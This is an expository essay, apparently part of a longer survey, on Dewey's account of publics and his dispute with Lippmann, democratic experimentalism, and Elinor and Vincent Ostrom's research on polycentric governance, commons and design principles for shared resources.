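Dewey and Weyl disagree on this point. Weyl wants institutions to let each group decide matters that mainly concern it, and Dewey could accept this as a rule of thumb, since such matters have few serious effects on outsiders. But Weyl also holds that groups matter in their own right, whereas Dewey values a church or a union only for its consequences. Anyone who cites Dewey in support of guaranteed autonomy for groups has misread him. A plural order built on his theory would need some authority able to intervene in its groups' internal affairs, and its advocates would have to say who holds that authority and who can remove them.

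Dewey has a standard for judging groups. A member of a robber band can take a full part in the band's affairs, but only by giving up abilities that other groups would have developed. The band has to isolate itself to survive. A good citizen's family, work and scientific or artistic associations, by contrast, enrich one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* quotes an earlier version of the standard from *Democracy and Education* (1916). There, Dewey judges a group by how many varied interests its members consciously share and how freely it deals with other groups.

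This is close to Simmel's account of secret societies that absorb their members. But Dewey is more hopeful than Simmel about the struggle between the individual and society. He recognises that a person may be one thing in church and another in business, and suffer for it, but he thinks a person's groups can reinforce one another and produce an integrated personality.

### Too many publics

American democracy developed in small communities. In Dewey's example, the settlers of a district build a schoolhouse, perhaps with their own hands, and hire a teacher through a committee. They can see who the school affects and meet them to discuss it. Railways, telegraphs and mass production then tied these places to distant organisations that their residents didn't control. Dewey calls the result the Great Society. He doesn't consider it a community, because the people in it affect one another without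 understanding how.

During the First World War, demand raised food prices, politicians urged American farmers to grow more, and many farmers took on mortgages. When the fighting ended, impoverished countries could no longer afford the food, leaving the farmers with debts, higher costs and a shrunken market. They could no more control these events than the weather. Dewey says that people feel such consequences without perceiving them, meaning that they suffer the effects but can't trace them to their origins. They are then unlikely to find others who share their problem.

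Dewey thinks the public still exists, but that "there are too many publics and too much of public concern" for people to cope with. Each set of consequences affects a different group of people, and these groups overlap with little to hold them together. Old political principles no longer offer much guidance. For example, Southerners who had always defended states' rights supported a national ban on alcohol, because local bans failed when liquor came in from outside. Many people lost interest in politics, and only about half of eligible voters voted.

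This diagnosis is the part of the book that is hardest to reconcile with enthusiasm for overlapping groups. Simmel thought that crossing circles make each person distinctive, whereas Dewey thought that crossing publics leave people confused about whom to join and what to demand. Creating more groups would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

Dewey's remedy is communication. The Great Society could become a "Great Community" if people investigated the consequences of what they do together and shared the findings widely. He wanted the daily press to publish social science soon enough to influence decisions, and he thought artists would need to present it, since few people would read a newspaper written like an academic quarterly. Legal freedom of speech would not be enough while commercial interests and hired publicity agents shaped opinion. Dewey presents these as necessary conditions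 and does not predict that anyone will meet them. A digital tool would serve his purpose if it helped the indebted farmer find out who else was in the same position and why.

### The dispute with Lippmann

The journalist Walter Lippmann had drawn a gloomier conclusion from many of the same facts in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). He argued that democratic theory relied on an "omnicompetent" citizen who could form a sound judgment on any public question, and that no such person existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as accepting that qualified experts should make decisions.

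Dewey concedes most of Lippmann's diagnosis. He thanks Lippmann in a footnote for ideas he uses throughout the discussion, and agrees that the omnicompetent citizen is an illusion. He doubts that one voter in a thousand reads the tariff schedules that supposedly decide elections. He accepts that investigating social problems is a job for experts.

Lippmann also made concessions. In *The Phantom Public* he left voters the power to back officeholders or their challengers. In *Public Opinion* he wanted bureaus of experts to supply facts to officials but stay out of the decisions. He and Dewey therefore agreed that experts should investigate and that ordinary citizens could not run a government from day to day. They disagreed about how much citizens could learn, and about whether the public should shape policy through discussion or only judge the people who made it.

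Dewey argues against rule by experts. If the masses are too ignorant and fickle to share in government, he says, they are also too unruly to obey a class of intellectuals, so the experts would need an ally. Allying with big business would make them its tools, while allying with the masses would mean sharing power after all. He adds that expertise works best on technical questions that arise once the general policy is settled.

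Dewey's best-known argument is that the person who wears a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, so they must consult people. Dewey says this consultation has to "force the administrative specialists to take account of the needs". A survey is not enough, because a careful expert could run one and still make every decision. People who cannot remove their rulers have no way to make them listen. Elections also lead to discussion beforehand, in which majorities often adjust their proposals to win over minorities.

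It is harder to establish whether citizens can judge what the experts' findings mean for them. Dewey says that nobody can know how well they would judge until inquiry and publicity have replaced secrecy and propaganda. That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from the voters of the 1920s that citizens are permanently incapable of judging. But it also means that no evidence then available could count against his optimism, so Lippmann's doubts on this question remain.

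### Intelligence in tools and customs

Dewey trusts ordinary citizens partly because he thinks a person's intelligence depends on what their society already knows, as well as on native ability. A mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not have done, without being cleverer than Newton, because earlier discoveries are now part of the tools and language the mechanic uses every day. Dewey calls this "embodied intelligence" and thinks it matters more for public affairs than differences in IQ. Better institutions would not change people's native abilities, but they would raise the level at which everyone could use them.

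Evans and colleagues made a similar point about writing, law and bureaucracy, and critics of artificial general intelligence have appealed to Dewey directly since 2021. But Dewey also describes how embodied intelligence can fail. People who ride in trolley cars and switch on electric lights benefit from science without understanding how it has changed their society, so they can't control those changes. He compares even successful business people to someone who builds a mill beside a river and can use the current but not control it. A tool helps a public to govern itself when it gives people knowledge that improves their judgments, but not when it does their work and leaves them as ignorant as before.

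Dewey writes that community in the fullest sense "must always remain a matter of face-to-face intercourse", a condition that anyone designing technology for large numbers of strangers must deal with. The Great Community can spread information and order relations among local communities, but it can't have all their qualities. People form lasting attachments in families and neighbourhoods. Print gives them only part of what they need to form an opinion, and they get the rest from conversation. He doubts that occupational groups could replace local ties unless those groups also grew out of direct contact.

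Dewey says that the public can't solve its most urgent problem, finding itself, unless local communal life revives. He offers little evidence for this beyond an appeal to a deep human need for settled relationships, and he leaves aside whether local life is likely to revive. A designer who relies on his account of community has to provide for meetings in person or argue that he was wrong to require them. Later experience might support that argument by showing that people can form strong attachments at a distance.

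### Policies as hypotheses

Dewey proposes that people use general ideas in politics as tools of inquiry and test them by how well they work. He also wants people to treat policies as "working hypotheses", observe the results of acting on them, and revise them readily. He criticizes individualists and collectivists who think they know the right policy before looking at the case. He would rather ask what follows from a particular distribution of freedom and authority under particular conditions than whether "the individual" should prevail over "society", which he considers a fruitless question.

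Dewey uses "experimental" to mean a habit of reasoning more than a laboratory procedure. Social experiments differ from physical ones because learning the result changes the thing under study. If people understood the laws of booms and depressions, they would immediately try to smooth out those swings. Better psychology would change how parents and teachers raised children, which would change human behaviour and call for further study. Dewey concludes that social science will never reach a final set of rules for managing people.

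The goals are open to revision too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who finds a giant rock across the path to the beach. The walker can climb it, go round it or blow it up, but may also decide that the beach isn't worth the trouble. This makes it harder to tell whether a political experiment has succeeded, because people may disagree about the goal and change their minds during the experiment. Dewey expects disagreements about the best course to continue, and hopes only that fewer will come from beliefs held without evidence.

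The method also works best for policies that people can undo. A government could use it far more safely to test a bus timetable than a new pathogen. Dewey names irreparable harm as a sign that an action concerns the public, and revising a policy afterwards can't repair such harm. He doesn't draw this limit himself, but it follows from the two parts of his theory.

### Dorf and Sabel's democratic experimentalism

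Dewey declined to recommend new political machinery, because he thought the public first had to discover itself. About seventy years later, American legal scholars proposed some. Unger (1996) used the phrase "democratic experimentalism" in *What should legal analysis become?*, and Dorf and Sabel (1998) developed the idea into a detailed scheme of government in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*.

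Dorf and Sabel wanted to solve a problem left by the New Deal of the 1930s, after which Congress handed much of its power to expert agencies in Washington. National rules rarely suited local conditions, and they went out of date. But a town left entirely to itself could not learn from other towns, and a local elite might capture it. Dorf and Sabel found a model for combining local freedom with shared learning in private firms that had adopted Japanese production methods. These firms compared themselves with their best rivals, let separate teams revise a design together, and traced each fault to its source. Because the teams had to exchange so much information, they could also catch one another's failures early.

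In government, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Congress authorises and pays for local reforms in a field such as job training, on condition that each place publicly declares its goals and proposes measures of progress.
2. A local "governance council" of officials studies what has worked elsewhere and chooses public agencies, charities or firms to provide the service for a fixed period.
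3. Residents help to shape the service and report its faults.
4. National agencies pool the results and base performance standards on the best practice found so far.
5. Each council reviews its providers, its methods and its original goals, and then begins another round.

Courts would check that the local experiments stayed within the law and respected people's rights. Someone who thought a police practice violated their rights could also use the pooled results to point to another city that kept order without it. Sabel and Simon's *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State* gives a shorter definition, in which central government allows local units wide discretion but measures their performance so that they keep learning and revising standards.

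Dorf and Sabel saw parts of this system emerging in the regulation of nuclear power plants, community policing, military procurement and child protection. They acknowledged that the governance council was "nowhere fully established", so in 1998 the complete design was still a hypothesis.

Dorf and Sabel keep much of Dewey. Like him, they describe democracy as a way to find and correct the unintended consequences of private dealings, and they let experience change goals as well as methods. Their bus example also includes what Dewey calls a public. Passengers know when they need to travel, and residents near a proposed stop will be the first to notice if it might attract crime. The residents don't use the service, but they bear its indirect consequences.

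Still, many of the citizens in their scheme use a service and already know that they have a stake in it and whom to complain to, whereas Dewey's indebted farmers knew neither. Local councils that compare results can improve a service with a known purpose, but they don't obviously help scattered people discover that they form a public.

These comparisons need care. Suppose a training scheme finds work for 60% of its trainees in one county and 45% in another. The difference may come from the scheme, or the first county may have more vacancies. Officials may also choose measures that make them look good. Letting councils revise their measures in consultation with one another reduces this problem, but makes results harder to compare over time.

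Legal scholars have been fairly open about democratic experimentalism's distance from Dewey. Tushnet (2003) thinks the approach has the forward-looking vision that liberal constitutional theory needs, and cites a study of school reform by James Liebman and Sabel whose title calls the new model a public laboratory "Dewey Barely Imagined". Tushnet (2012), in *Reflections on Democratic Experimentalism in the Progressive Tradition*, suggests that the approach descends from Dewey's pragmatism, but roots it in the Progressive ideal of an administrative state guided by expert judgment. That ideal is in tension with Dewey's warnings about experts. Whether the scheme avoids the dangers he described depends on how much power its residents have over the officials on the council.

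### Does Dewey impose one ideal of the good life?

Dewey called democracy a way of life and wanted it to influence the family, school, industry and religion as well as government. In Frega and Trifirò (2010), *Pragmatist and Democracy*, the philosopher Robert Talisse argues that this makes Deweyan democracy unsuitable for a plural society.

Talisse relies on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that free people who reason well will still reach different conclusions about religion, morality and the purpose of life. Talisse adds a principle of legitimacy, that a state may use force only in ways it could in principle justify to every citizen. Dewey's democracy aims at "growth", the continuing development of each person through shared activity. Talisse argues that reasonable people can reject this ideal, so a state that shapes its institutions to promote growth coerces some citizens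 in the service of a moral doctrine they have good reason to refuse. Talisse considers this especially damaging for pragmatists, because they are supposed to take account of life as people experience it, and deep disagreement is a large part of that experience.

Talisse rightly rejects the reply that reasonable pluralism is a philosophers' invention, since anyone can find the disagreement in a newspaper. A better reply draws on Dewey's own texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he expected conflicts of value to persist and offered his ideal as a standard for criticism, not a blueprint for institutions. He also thought individuals had to find their own way, without having doctrines or social roles imposed on them. In *The public and its problems* he criticises both conservatives and revolutionaries for educating children towards a fixed goal. Much of the way of life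 he advocated would spread by example and persuasion within families, workplaces and churches, where Talisse's principle about state force doesn't apply.

The reply succeeds as long as Dewey's ideal stays separate from his test for state action. For example, a strict religious community whose adult members willingly avoid outsiders does badly by the standard Dewey applied to the robber band, because it has little free exchange with other groups. But if it causes no serious harm to anyone outside, no public arises and the state has no reason to act. The community's children are a harder case, because Dewey treats dependents as specially in the public's care. A state could insist that they learn to read and know the law without endorsing growth as the purpose of life. But if it counted a narrow range of friendships as an injury, it would be enforcing Dewey's ideal, and Talisse's objection would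 apply in full.

Talisse would replace Dewey's moral ideal with an argument from Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. To believe something is to take it as true, and nobody can sincerely say "I believe it's raining, but it's not". People also can't believe at will that a stranger has exactly 27 dollars in one pocket; they need a reason. So everyone who holds beliefs, whatever their religion or morality, is committed to responding to reasons. Doing this properly requires free speech, open debate and access to other people's experience, which Talisse thinks only a democracy can secure.

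This starting point is much harder to reject than growth, but it supports less. A ruler who protected free inquiry but never held an election might give people most of what they need to test their beliefs. To show that people should also share in power, a Peircean has to explain why such a ruler could not be trusted to keep listening, and Dewey's argument about the shoe is a good place to begin.

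## 1961 to 2012: Ostrom on commons and polycentric governance

Dewey thought that every set of far-reaching consequences creates its own public, but he didn't say what form of government could serve so many publics at once. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) applied Dewey's definition of a public to that problem in American cities. A metropolitan area might contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts for services such as water. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge the units into one large government. Ostrom and his co-authors call this ideal "Gargantua" and deny that having many governments is a fault in itself.

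Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), who was married to Vincent, tested the argument on police departments. She then studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, work for which she shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Writers on AI governance have drawn on both lines of research since 2020.

### Many governments in one metropolis

The public that a service affects can be almost any size. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but could not control it, because the problem extended far beyond the city's boundaries. Counties around Los Angeles therefore set up air pollution districts, and the state of California took a growing part. Conversely, the electorate of a city of three million is probably the wrong body to plan a neighbourhood playground, since hardly any of those voters will use it.

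Ostrom and colleagues want three groups to match as closely as possible: the people inside a government's boundaries, the people a service affects, and the people whose interests officials consider when making decisions about it. These groups don't match when a city discharges its sewage downstream, because the people below the outfall are affected but have no say. Nobody can create a separate government for every public, and publics change, so governments must cooperate or take their disputes to a court or a higher level of government.

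They can also separate paying for a service from producing it. After Lakewood, near Los Angeles, became a city in 1954, it bought most of its services from the county. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its supporting services, so a small city could choose how much policing to buy and still use a large producer. But city officials had less control over staff they didn't employ, and they learned less about what was happening on their streets.

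Like Dorf and Sabel later, Ostrom and colleagues say little about publics that have not yet recognized themselves as publics. They mostly ask how to fit governments to publics whose boundaries can already be identified. But they share Dewey's fear that a public may disappear from view, and they predict that this will happen in Gargantua, where residents might wait two or three years for a new sidewalk even if they paid for it themselves.

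Independent governments can also coerce one another. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct and required neighbouring areas to join the city if they wanted the water. Resentment over this blocked similar projects, and a coalition of cities later formed a joint district to bring in water from the Colorado River. The article rightly treats this as a success for negotiation, but the communities that had already joined Los Angeles did not regain their independence.

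### What makes an order polycentric

Polycentric governance is governance by many decision centres that are formally independent but take account of one another under shared rules. The 1961 article defined the centres' independence and said that only research could show whether they worked together as a system. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected rules there. He borrowed a fuller definition from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in which many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

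Each part of the definition excludes something that people often confuse with polycentric governance. Independence excludes ordinary decentralisation, in which a central government lends powers to local offices and can take them back. Mutual adjustment excludes governments that ignore each other. Shared rules exclude systems in which the strongest unit gets its way. Fragmentation requires only many units. Ten towns that pump from the same groundwater without regard to one another are fragmented, and they may well pump it dry. If they can sign contracts, sue each other and rely on a court to enforce its judgments, they begin to form a polycentric system.

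Vincent Ostrom contrasts this with a monocentric system, in which one office has the final monopoly over making, enforcing and changing law. He accepts that power will be unequal, because laws need somebody with the authority to punish. He would divide that authority among courts, legislatures and levels of government, as James Madison had proposed for the United States, so that those who enforce the rules must obey them too. The arrangement fails if one group gains control of every centre. A country with a polycentric constitution can therefore have a monocentric government in practice, for instance when one party controls the courts, the legislature and the cities.

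A polycentric system can also be inefficient. Ostrom argues that it performs well only if the size of its governments roughly matches the effects of the services they provide, they have arrangements for acting jointly when that would benefit several of them, and they have some way to settle their conflicts. People who use "polycentric" as a term of praise can easily overlook these conditions.

### The police studies

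Elinor Ostrom's police research in the 1970s tested reformers' belief that large departments give better service. In Indianapolis, she and her colleagues compared small suburbs that had their own police with similar nearby neighbourhoods that relied on the city's department. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether they had called the police, what the police had done, and how they rated the service. *Riding in Cars with Boys*, a paper on this fieldwork, credits her with developing a community-centred way to measure policing, using surveys of the people it served.

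The team extended the work to Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville. No study found a large centralised department that did better across the range of measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments produced more from the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few.

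In the studies, metropolitan areas did best with many separate producers of direct services, such as patrol, but few producers of support services, such as radio communications and crime laboratories. This makes sense because patrol officers benefit from knowing a neighbourhood, while a laboratory needs costly equipment and can analyse evidence from anywhere. The results therefore support choosing the scale separately for each task rather than a general rule that small is better.

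Comparing similar neighbourhoods rules out some alternative explanations but not all. People who cared most about policing may have moved to the suburbs, and residents who know their officers may rate them generously. The studies also measured service quality but not fairness between places. A wealthy suburb can run an excellent police force partly because it doesn't share its taxes with the poorer city next door.

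### The herders' dilemma

Before the police studies, Elinor Ostrom wrote her doctoral thesis on a groundwater basin near Los Angeles. Users were pumping out so much water that the sea was starting to seep in. They responded by forming associations, negotiating limits, going to court and setting up public districts. When a colleague asked in 1981 how these arrangements were faring, she said she didn't know. One of her students checked and found them still working.

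Groundwater is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to fence off and what one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of such a resource were bound to ruin it. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, expresses Hardin's argument as a game between two herders who share a meadow. Each herder can graze either half the number of animals the meadow can feed or as many as would be profitable. The table gives the first herder's profit, then the second's.

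| | Second herder keeps to the limit | Second herder exceeds it |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| First herder keeps to the limit | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| First herder exceeds it | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first herder earns one unit more by exceeding the limit, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both exceed it and earn nothing, although they could have earned 10 each.

Many economists and ecologists concluded that a government had to step in. A fine of 2 would work if inspectors never made mistakes, since exceeding the limit would then earn 9 instead of 11. But suppose that they fine a herder who breaks the limit with probability *y* and wrongly fine one who keeps to it with probability *x*. If the other herder keeps to the limit, doing the same pays better only when

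10 − 2*x* > 11 − 2*y*, or *y* − *x* > 0.5.

The condition is the same if the other herder exceeds the limit. Inspectors who are right 70% of the time have *y* = 0.7 and *x* = 0.3, a difference of only 0.4. Keeping to the limit then earns 9.4 and exceeding it earns 9.6, so the meadow is still overgrazed. With this fine, inspectors have to be right more than 75% of the time.

Ostrom suggests that the herders could instead agree on their own limits and pay someone to enforce the agreement. They know a great deal about the meadow and can see each other's animals. If enforcement costs *e* and they share the cost equally, each earns 10 − *e*/2, which is more than zero whenever *e* is less than 20.

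This solution appears to assume the cooperation it was meant to explain. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom points out that good rules benefit every user, including those who did nothing to create them, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Monitoring raises the same problem. Conventional theory therefore predicted that people stuck in the original dilemma would also fail to organise to solve it. Case studies showed that some groups succeeded and others did not.

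Part of the confusion concerned property. Hardin had imagined a pasture open to all, but many shared resources have well-defined users. Edella Schlager and Ostrom distinguished the rights to enter a resource, take from it, manage it, exclude others, and sell any of these rights. Scholars who looked only for the right to sell often concluded that users had no property, but that right mattered less than the literature had claimed. In Schlager's study of coastal fisheries, fishers who could enter, harvest and manage were able to organise themselves, and the power to exclude outsiders helped them further.

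### Eight design principles, as seen in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals near the Spanish city of Valencia met in a monastery to approve rules for dividing the water. Some of the rules were already centuries old, and farmers in the area still irrigate under similar ones. Valencia is one of the cases Ostrom studied to find what long-lasting institutions had in common. She had hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but the rules varied too much, so she settled on eight more general features, which she called design principles.

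1. Clear boundaries: people know who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia, the right to water belongs to the land. Fields that farmers irrigated before the Christian conquest of 1238 have a full right, while other land gets water only in times of abundance or not at all.
2. Rules that fit local conditions: limits on use suit the place and correspond to what users contribute. Water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, and each farmer takes as much as the crops need without wasting any. During a severe drought, the neediest crops take priority. Those who receive more water pay more of the fees.
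3. A say in the rules: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. The farmers on each canal meet every two or three years to elect officials, including a chief officer called the syndic, who must farm land on that canal.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users either answer to the users or are users themselves. Ditch-riders patrol the canals under the syndic's supervision, and farmers waiting for their turn keep an eye on everyone.
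5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. Fifteenth-century records survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. Guards there could impose heavy fines but usually charged a few pennies.
6. Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes: users and officials can easily get a hearing. The syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday. They use no lawyers and decide at once, and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.
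7. Freedom to organise: outside governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Valencia's water court has kept its authority through many changes of government.
8. Nested organisations, for resources that belong to larger systems: each level handles the problems that arise there. Farmers run their own canal, but the syndics decide together when all seven canals should switch to the rules for low water.

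The nested organisations resemble Simmel's concentric circles more than his intersecting ones. A Valencian farmer belongs to a canal because of where the farm is, and to the wider system because of the canal. Polycentric governance also allows units to cross, such as a smog district that crosses city boundaries, but this list offers little direct support for institutions based on crossing memberships.

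### Why people keep the rules

The records from Castellón give a rough idea of how often farmers obeyed the water rules. About 1,000 households each had perhaps 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The guards recorded about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. They must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers obeyed about 97% of the time.

Ostrom explains this by a conditional promise. Each farmer is willing to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most others do the same. Nobody wants to be the only one who goes without. Farmers therefore need to know what their neighbours are doing, which gives them a private reason to watch the canal. Watching also takes little effort, because the next farmer in line is already there. This largely explains why people monitor each other when, in theory, they should leave it to somebody else.

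Small fines fit the same explanation. A small fine shows everyone that cheats get caught, without embittering a farmer who took water once to save a crop. People who know one another can also tell which response a situation requires. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka stole wood from the common forest. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass, and the thieves took only what they needed. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, the men responded to a drought by patrolling the dikes together every night, because a single breach could have done great damage.

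*Governing the Commons* does not prove that the eight principles cause institutions to last. Ostrom chose these cases because they had endured, described the list as "still quite speculative", and declined to call the principles necessary. She also examined failures and fragile cases, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia, but she drew up the list after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new cases. She never claimed that farmers had the principles in mind, and later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a less confusing name.

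### Experiments on talk and punishment

Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time. The title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) refers to Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements are mere words unless somebody can enforce them. In the experiments, eight people at computer terminals each divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid a fixed return, and a shared pool, whose return per token fell as the group invested more.

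In the standard version, a token in the safe investment paid 5 units. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, the pool paid 23*X* − 0.25*X*² in total, which the players shared in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group's gain from using the pool was therefore 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which peaks at 324 when *X* is 36. Players who each pursue their own profit should invest 8 tokens apiece, or 64 in all, which reduces the gain to 128.

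With no chance to communicate, players invested even more than 64 tokens and so did worse than the theory of self-interest predicted. Ostrom and colleagues then tried three changes:

- Some groups could talk face to face but still made their decisions in private, so nobody could enforce a promise. Theory said that talk would make no difference. In fact it greatly increased earnings, especially when groups could talk repeatedly, although some players broke their word.
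- Other groups could not talk, but players could pay a fee to fine someone else. They did this far more often than the zero times that theory predicted. The fines improved use of the pool but cost so much that they wiped out the benefit. Some players appeared to fine others in revenge.
- A further set of groups could talk and decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Those that adopted one reached about 90% of the best possible result, even after paying for the fines.

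The last result should be interpreted with caution, because groups that chose to adopt fines may have been more cooperative from the start. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that communication improved cooperation without punishment, but that punishment by peers did not improve it, with or without communication. The evidence for communication is thus stronger than the evidence for punishment. This is hard to reconcile with *Governing the Commons*, which stresses monitoring and sanctions, but a few dozen rounds in a laboratory can hardly show what sustains an agreement for several generations.

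Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar game in Colombian villages whose residents depended on local forests. In five villages, people could discuss their decisions. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Villagers under the imposed rule took more from the forest in the game than those who had talked. A weakly enforced outside rule can apparently lead to worse results than no rule, perhaps because people stop treating restraint as their own responsibility.

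### The review of the principles

By 2010 there were enough field studies to check Ostrom's design principles more widely. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112. They scored each study from 1, highly unsupportive of the principles, to 5, highly supportive. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine largely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so a good deal of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

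Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. They concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, but proposed splitting three of them. One was the principle of clear boundaries, which they split into boundaries around the users and boundaries around the resource. User boundaries had stronger support, which suggests that a community can sometimes manage a fishery without knowing exactly where the fish go.

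Nested organisations were the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it was significant at 10%. This matters for anyone who cites Ostrom in support of large polycentric systems, because nesting is the principle that deals with scale. Studies of single communities may be poorly suited to testing it.

The review has other weaknesses. Many case studies didn't mention every principle, and the coders left out cases whose outcomes were unclear. They also accepted the original authors' judgments, and an author who admires a community may be more likely to notice its good institutions. A link between a principle and success doesn't show that the principle caused the success, since people who already trust one another may find it easier to both set up a local court and look after a forest.

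### No panaceas

Ostrom warned repeatedly against treating self-government as a cure for everything. In Ingram and Hong's volume, she stresses that only some users of shared resources organise successfully, and she objects to any single "optimal" policy, whether private ownership or state control. *Going beyond panaceas* (2007), which she wrote with Marco Janssen and John Anderies, extends the objection to community management. Governments that suddenly hand a forest to local people without explaining the new arrangements may speed up its destruction.

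Field comparisons support her caution. In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers tended to grow more food, share water more evenly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. With forests, the type of owner explained much less. One comparison of 163 forests in several countries found no significant difference in density between official protected areas and other forests. Another study, of 178 groups of forest users, found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring. Ostrom concluded that ownership mattered less than whether the rules suited the forest and whether users thought them fair.

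A commons that spans the whole planet is much harder to govern. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom and four colleagues, 1999) lists reasons why local lessons might not carry over. Billions of people share no common culture or history, the pace of change leaves little time to learn, and international agreements usually bind only the states that consent. There is also only one globe to experiment with, whereas villages can copy their neighbours' successes and avoid their failures. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and firms should act without waiting for a global treaty, because action at many levels would achieve something while negotiations continued. She didn't claim that such action could replace the negotiations, and she acknowledged that some would leave the effort to others and that factories might move to places with weaker rules.

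Like Dewey's experiments, polycentric learning depends on mistakes that people can recover from, such as a village losing a season's catch. Ostrom's work therefore shows little about catastrophic risks.

### Power and inequality within communities

The irrigators and herders in *Governing the Commons* lived side by side, expected their children to inherit their land, and cared about their reputations. Ostrom adds that the members of each group did not differ greatly in wealth, skill, ethnicity or other ways that might have divided them. This is probably the most important condition for advocates of plural technology to remember, because they want people to cooperate across such differences. Her cases show that people with much in common can govern themselves, but they don't establish how far strangers or old enemies can govern themselves by the same means.

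Agrawal and Gibson (1999), in *Enchantment and Disenchantment*, object that conservation programmes often treat communities as small, harmonious and united by shared norms. Real communities contain people with conflicting interests and unequal power, and programmes that ignore this may strengthen whoever is already in charge. Bina Agarwal (2001), in *Participatory Exclusions*, studied community forestry in India and Nepal and found that women often had little voice in the groups that made the rules. When such a group closed a forest to let it recover, the forest was a success on paper, but women who gathered firewood might have to walk much further for it.

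The design principles partly answer this objection. A group that excludes women breaks the principle that most of those affected should have a say, and a rule that makes women bear most of the burdens breaks the principle that benefits and burdens should correspond. But "most" can still leave out a minority, and a village could formally satisfy the first principle while its poorer members stayed silent at meetings. The principles describe long-lasting institutions, which can still be unjust.

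Fairness depends on more than how a resource is divided. Ostrom describes a federation of nine irrigation societies in the Philippines that shared water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials each supplied. The three largest contributors provided 48% of the labour and materials and received 55% of the water, while the societies downstream often ran short. Yet in a survey, nobody named the division of water as a major problem. Many downstream farmers also belonged to other societies, where they had better-watered land that helped make up for their dry fields. Intersecting memberships of the kind Simmel described seem to have softened an inequality between groups, though they could do so only for farmers who had land in more than one place.

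In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), Ostrom lists "local tyrannies" and unfair discrimination among the weaknesses of purely local control, along with stagnation and a lack of scientific information. She considered such abuses an argument for polycentric systems, in which people mistreated by a local elite can appeal to a court or another level of government. This answers the problem better than an appeal to community spirit would, but it relies on an outside authority that is strong enough to protect those people and willing to leave the community alone the rest of the time. It also brings her close to Dewey, who refused to guarantee any group a protected sphere, since on this view a group's freedom to organise does not include the freedom to oppress.

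### Knowledge as a commons

Ostrom extended her approach beyond natural resources with Charlotte Hess, a librarian at the research workshop the Ostroms had founded at Indiana University. Their edited book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007) covers resources such as scientific journals, digital archives and libraries. Knowledge fits awkwardly into the theory because any number of people can use a theorem, while a fish that one person catches is gone for everyone else. In her classification of goods, Ostrom listed knowledge with national defence and weather forecasts as a public good, one that is hard to withhold and that use doesn't diminish.

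Hess and Ostrom dealt with this by separating ideas from the objects that record them, such as articles and databases, and from the facilities that store those objects. Using an idea leaves it intact, whereas a library has limited space and a website can handle only limited traffic. "Commons" therefore became a broader term for a resource that a group shares and that is prone to conflicts between individual and common interests.

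Herders on a meadow needed to take less, but an online archive of research papers rarely suffers because too many people read it. It is more likely to suffer because researchers don't bother to deposit their work, or because nobody pays to keep old files readable. Publishers can also enclose what had been widely available by raising subscription prices or restricting access through licences. The archive's users therefore mostly need to contribute more and to prevent others from enclosing what they have built.

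This changes what the design principles would require. Boundaries kept outsiders away from Valencia's water, but the people who run an archive usually want as many readers as possible and mainly need to limit who may add or alter material. Monitors would have to check the quality of contributions more than the amount people take. Hess and Ostrom noted that these principles came from studies of small and fairly homogeneous groups, and left it to further research whether the principles apply to anything as large and complex as the knowledge commons.

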